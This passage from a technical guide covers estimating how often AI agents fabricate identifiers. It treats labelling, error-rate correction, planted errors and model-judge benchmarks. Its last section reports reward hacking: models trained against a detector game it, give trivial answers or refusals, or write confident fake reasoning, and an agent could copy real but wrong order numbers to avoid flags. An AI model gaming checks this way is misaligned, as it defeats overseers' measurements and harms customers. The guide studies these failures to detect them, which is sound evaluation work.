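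An evaluator can make the same adjustment by labelling a random sample from each group and weighting each label by the number of identifiers it represents. Because misses are rare, the resulting estimate of sensitivity can vary widely. Suppose a check flags 400 of 10,000 mentions, and labelling shows that 205 of the 400 are fabricated. The evaluator then labels 200 of the 9,600 that passed, so each label represents 48 mentions. Finding one fabrication in that sample would give an estimated sensitivity of 81%, finding two would give 68%, and finding none would give 100%. If the check had missed 51 fabrications, about a third of such samples would contain none.

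Finding rare errors by hand takes a lot of reading. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews and found 20 hallucinations. They worked without seeing any detector's output. This is good practice for identifiers too, since a labeller who sees a flag may look harder for a fault. The sample should cover both tool calls and answers. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examines agents in industrial workflows, annotators found 70 hallucinations in actions and 58 in responses.

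### Do the labellers agree, and on what?

At least two people should label part of the sample independently. Their raw agreement is misleading when fabrications are rare. Two people who each marked 2.6% of identifiers at random would agree on 95% of them. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Labellers who chose at random would have a κ of about 0, and perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, report a κ of 0.81 between two people who labelled 300 answers to general-knowledge questions.

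High agreement doesn't help if the labellers answer the wrong question. Valjakka and colleagues compared model judges' labels for 900 answers with human labels of factual correctness. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers and missed 4 hallucinations when instructed to flag anything the reference answer didn't support. It wrongly flagged 76 and missed 47 when instructed to flag only contradictions and false claims. For identifiers, the labelling guide should include separate questions on whether a source exists, whether the model made up the string, and whether the string refers to the right record.

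### Correcting the rate

The observed rate consists of fabrications that the check caught and legitimate identifiers that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

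If a check with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 4% of mentions, the true fabrication rate is (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 mentions, 256 would be fabricated, and the check would flag 205 of them and miss 51. It would also flag 195 of the 9,744 legitimate identifiers, so about half of its 400 flags would be false alarms.

If the labels are a random sample from the same batch, weighting them as above gives the same answer as the formula. The formula is useful for applying a known sensitivity and specificity to a new batch.

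The result depends heavily on specificity, because nearly all identifiers are legitimate. With the observed rate still at 4% and sensitivity at 0.80:

| Specificity | False-alarm rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 3.8% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 2.6% |
| 0.97 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.96 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 5% | −1.3% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity changes the corrected rate by about half, while lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 only raises it from 2.6% to 2.9%. A negative corrected rate means that the specificity is wrong for this batch or that the observed rate fell below the false-alarm rate by chance, and reporting it as zero hides the problem.

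In a real example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data can't rule out zero. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 women without HIV.

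The standard error shows how many labels are enough. Write p for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. With n mentions in the batch, m₀ labelled legitimate identifiers and m₁ labelled fabrications, it is

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the batch of 10,000 mentions, a labelled sample of 200 legitimate and 100 fabricated mentions gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, half the estimate. With 2,000 legitimate mentions labelled instead of 200, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

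Mentions from the same run are not independent, so it is safer to resample whole runs, as before, and redraw the sensitivity and specificity each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) repeats this procedure 10,000 times, resampling scientific papers instead of runs.

### Can two agents share a correction?

Labelling is expensive, so an evaluator might measure a check's error rates on one agent and reuse them for another. Lee and colleagues show that this works if a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows what can happen when errors also depend on other factors.

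Fiedler compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was especially bad at spotting Gemma's mistakes, and its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies every error. An alternative estimator called PPI++, which needs labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

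Checks on identifiers probably have the same weakness, because agents differ in the kinds of errors they make. It is easy to catch an agent that invents long keys, but harder to catch one that picks the wrong row. The evaluator therefore needs separate labels for each agent, unless they have shown that the check performs equally well on both.

### Planting errors

Since natural misses are so rare, evaluators can also make their own. They take traces that people have confirmed to be clean, replace one identifier in each, and count how many replacements the check catches. In the example of the customer returning items from order W1042, where a tool had returned items I-5583 and I-2207, the replacements might be:

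| Planted error | Replacement | Trace check | Existence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | I-5583 becomes I-7719 | Catches it | Misses it if that item exists |
| Transposed | W1042 becomes W1024 | Catches it, unless W1024 has another source | Misses it if that order exists |
| Wrong row | I-5583 becomes I-2207 | Misses it | Misses it |

Catch rates should be kept separate for each type of planted error. If a trace check catches 98% of invented and transposed identifiers but no wrong-row ones, it will catch 65% overall when the three types are planted in equal numbers, but only about 20% for an agent whose natural errors are 80% wrong-row. Wrong-row identifiers also aren't fabrications, so they don't belong in the sensitivity used to correct a fabrication rate. Planting harmless changes, such as "#w1042" for W1042, is also useful for measuring false alarms.

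A replacement in the middle of a run has to be consistent with the later turns. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* alters one turn of an agent's run and then rewrites the later turns to match. In one case, a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports 8 in the altered turn. Even so, people who inspected samples of the altered runs judged only 92% of the English alterations and 84% of the Chinese ones valid.

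#### Why planted errors can be easier to catch

The planting process can leave clues about which examples contain planted errors. Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of their planted examples of one type of error ended with a question beginning "Would you like", so a detector could recognise them without reading the tool response. Answers with added or missing content also stood out by their length. They corrected both problems. *PARALLAX* (2026) uses a control detector that relies only on the surface text as a general test for such clues. If this control does well, the other detectors' scores may also reflect wording.

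Natural errors can also be subtler than planted ones. *GridAnchor* (2026) tests detectors on messages between agents that manage an energy system, with a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding errors without raising false alarms. Its own detector scored 0.846 on planted errors but 0.457 when natural hallucinations counted as well. The score fell even though counting them raised the share of messages with errors from 3.7% to 9.1%, which normally makes a high score easier to reach.

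Random strings make poor planted test cases for identifiers because they match real records less often than the ones a model invents. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, describes a compromise it calls *semi-natural* data, in which researchers withhold information so that a model makes its own mistakes. An evaluator could remove an order number from a tool response, let the agent continue, and collect whatever it writes instead. Those strings come from the model, although the situation is still artificial.

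### Can a model judge audit the whole trace?

Much of this work is needed because model judges do not yet seem able to read a trace and point to every error. Three benchmarks suggest this, although none includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Ivanov and colleagues' ToolHACE tests whether a detector can find errors in the answer an agent writes after a tool has responded. Apart from correct answers, it has four categories:

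- **Answer mismatch**: the answer contradicts the tool response.
- **Overgeneration**: it adds something the response doesn't support.
- **Missing tool**: it offers or claims an action that no available tool can perform.
- **Undergeneration**: it leaves out something the user needed.

A wrong order number would usually count as an answer mismatch. Without special training, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 scored 66 to 68 out of 100 for marking the exact words that were wrong, but only 51 to 56 on mismatches. Qwen3.5-2B, a far smaller model, scored about 79 overall and 72 on mismatches after training on ToolHACE. Its training errors were planted in the same way as the test errors, so it may do worse on natural ones. The mix of errors also differed, with omissions making up 22% of the planted errors but 33% of the hallucinations that Ivanov and colleagues collected from four small models.

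Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *AgentHallu*. They collected 693 agent runs, 443 of which contained a hallucination, and asked 13 models to find the earliest step whose correction would have fixed the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with the standard prompt, at 41.1%. On tool-use errors, which include wrong arguments, five leading proprietary models averaged 11.6%, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19.4%. Guessing would get 7.2%. People found tool-use tasks comparatively easy, with annotators initially agreeing on the responsible step in 85.4% of cases, more than in any other domain.

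These scores underestimate how well judges would do on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues discarded every run on which four model judges agreed. Reading the run one step at a time raised GPT-5's score from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as much text. *FALAT* (2026), a later method that follows dependencies between steps, found the responsible step in 46.0% of one set of failed runs and 29.1% of another.

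*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, the newest of the three benchmarks, tests whether 14 models can tell if a run contains a hallucination. Half the runs do, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best in Chinese, at 64.6%. Most models were close to 50% in Chinese. On factual text, the best model reached about 84% in both languages.

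The same study compared its planted errors with the natural ones in AgentHallu. Judges that caught more of one also caught more of the other, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation for overall accuracy was only 0.17. One possible reason is that 64% of the AgentHallu runs contain a hallucination, so a judge that flags nearly everything does better there. Planted errors may therefore be a fair way to rank judges by how much they catch while being a poor predictor of how often their verdicts will be right.

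### A layered procedure

A program can settle most identifiers without a judge. The judge then gets a narrow question about one string, which is easier than auditing a whole run:

1. **Exact match.** Search the source set for the whole identifier and record where it came from.
2. **Normalised match.** Repeat the search after removing harmless differences in format.
3. **Existence lookup.** Look up whatever is still unmatched, and record whether it exists, doesn't exist or can't be checked. An opaque key with no source stays flagged even if it exists.
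4. **Model judge.** Ask about the remainder, such as aliases, defaults and links assembled from parts. The judge needs the full log, since judges tend to reject values whose source they can't see, and it should be able to answer "undecided".
5. **Human sample.** Label some identifiers from every group, including the exact matches.

Suppose 10,000 mentions go through these steps:

| Group | Mentions | Labelled | Fabricated in sample | Estimate for the group |
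|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised match | 600 | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| Accepted by the judge | 150 | 50 | 4 | 12 |
| Flagged or undecided | 250 | 125 | 100 | 200 |

The estimate is 218 fabrications, or 2.2%. It is least certain for the largest group, where finding none in a sample of 300 only rules out rates above about 1%. That group could therefore contain up to 90 more fabrications, which would raise the total rate to 3.1%. Long random keys almost never match by coincidence, so most of the exact matches chosen for labeling should be short numbers. None of these steps reliably detects a real identifier that belongs to the wrong record, which requires comparing the record with what the agent said about it.

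### What to report

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report a judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and weaken their claims when those numbers are poor. For fabricated identifiers, a reader needs at least:

- the rules for extracting and normalising identifiers, and the text that counts as a source
- the raw counts and the denominator, with tool calls and answers separate
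- coverage, so that an agent that names nothing doesn't appear perfect
- the date of the knowledge source, and how many lookups failed
- the observed and corrected rates, with intervals that allow for mentions from the same run
- sensitivity and specificity, how many labels they rest on, how the evaluator drew the sample, and which agent produced it
- the question the labellers answered, and their agreement
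- the catch rate for each type of planted error
- the judge's model and instructions
- whether anyone has trained the agent on the check or used the check to block its output

### When agents are trained or gated on the check

The last item matters because a check can lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The simplest case is a *gate*, which blocks every flagged identifier. In the batch with a corrected rate of 2.6%, a gate would remove all 400 flagged mentions and let through 9,600, including the 51 fabrications that the check missed. Running the same check on those 9,600 gives a rate of zero, which the formula would correct to −2.6% using the old sensitivity and specificity. Those values no longer apply because the gate has removed everything the check can flag, so the check's sensitivity on the remaining output is zero.

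Retries can add fabrications to the output. If the agent replaces the 400 blocked identifiers and 100 of the replacements are guesses that pass the check, the output contains 151 fabrications, but the measured rate is still zero.

Training gives a model more opportunity to exploit a check's weaknesses. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a model trained to write hallucinations that are hard for a detector to catch. When the detector's feedback was its only reward, the model produced text that earned the reward but was not necessarily hallucinated. After the researchers added tests to prevent this, the model began giving trivial answers or refusing to answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in reasoning, where rewarding answers that merely look logical teaches a model to write confident but fake explanations.

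An agent trained to avoid flags from a trace check could learn to copy any real order number from the log when it can't find the right one. The fabrication rate would fall, but more customers would end up with the wrong order. To detect this, developers need a second check that isn't used in training, such as a comparison with the record, and a human review of a new sample of passed identifiers after each training round.
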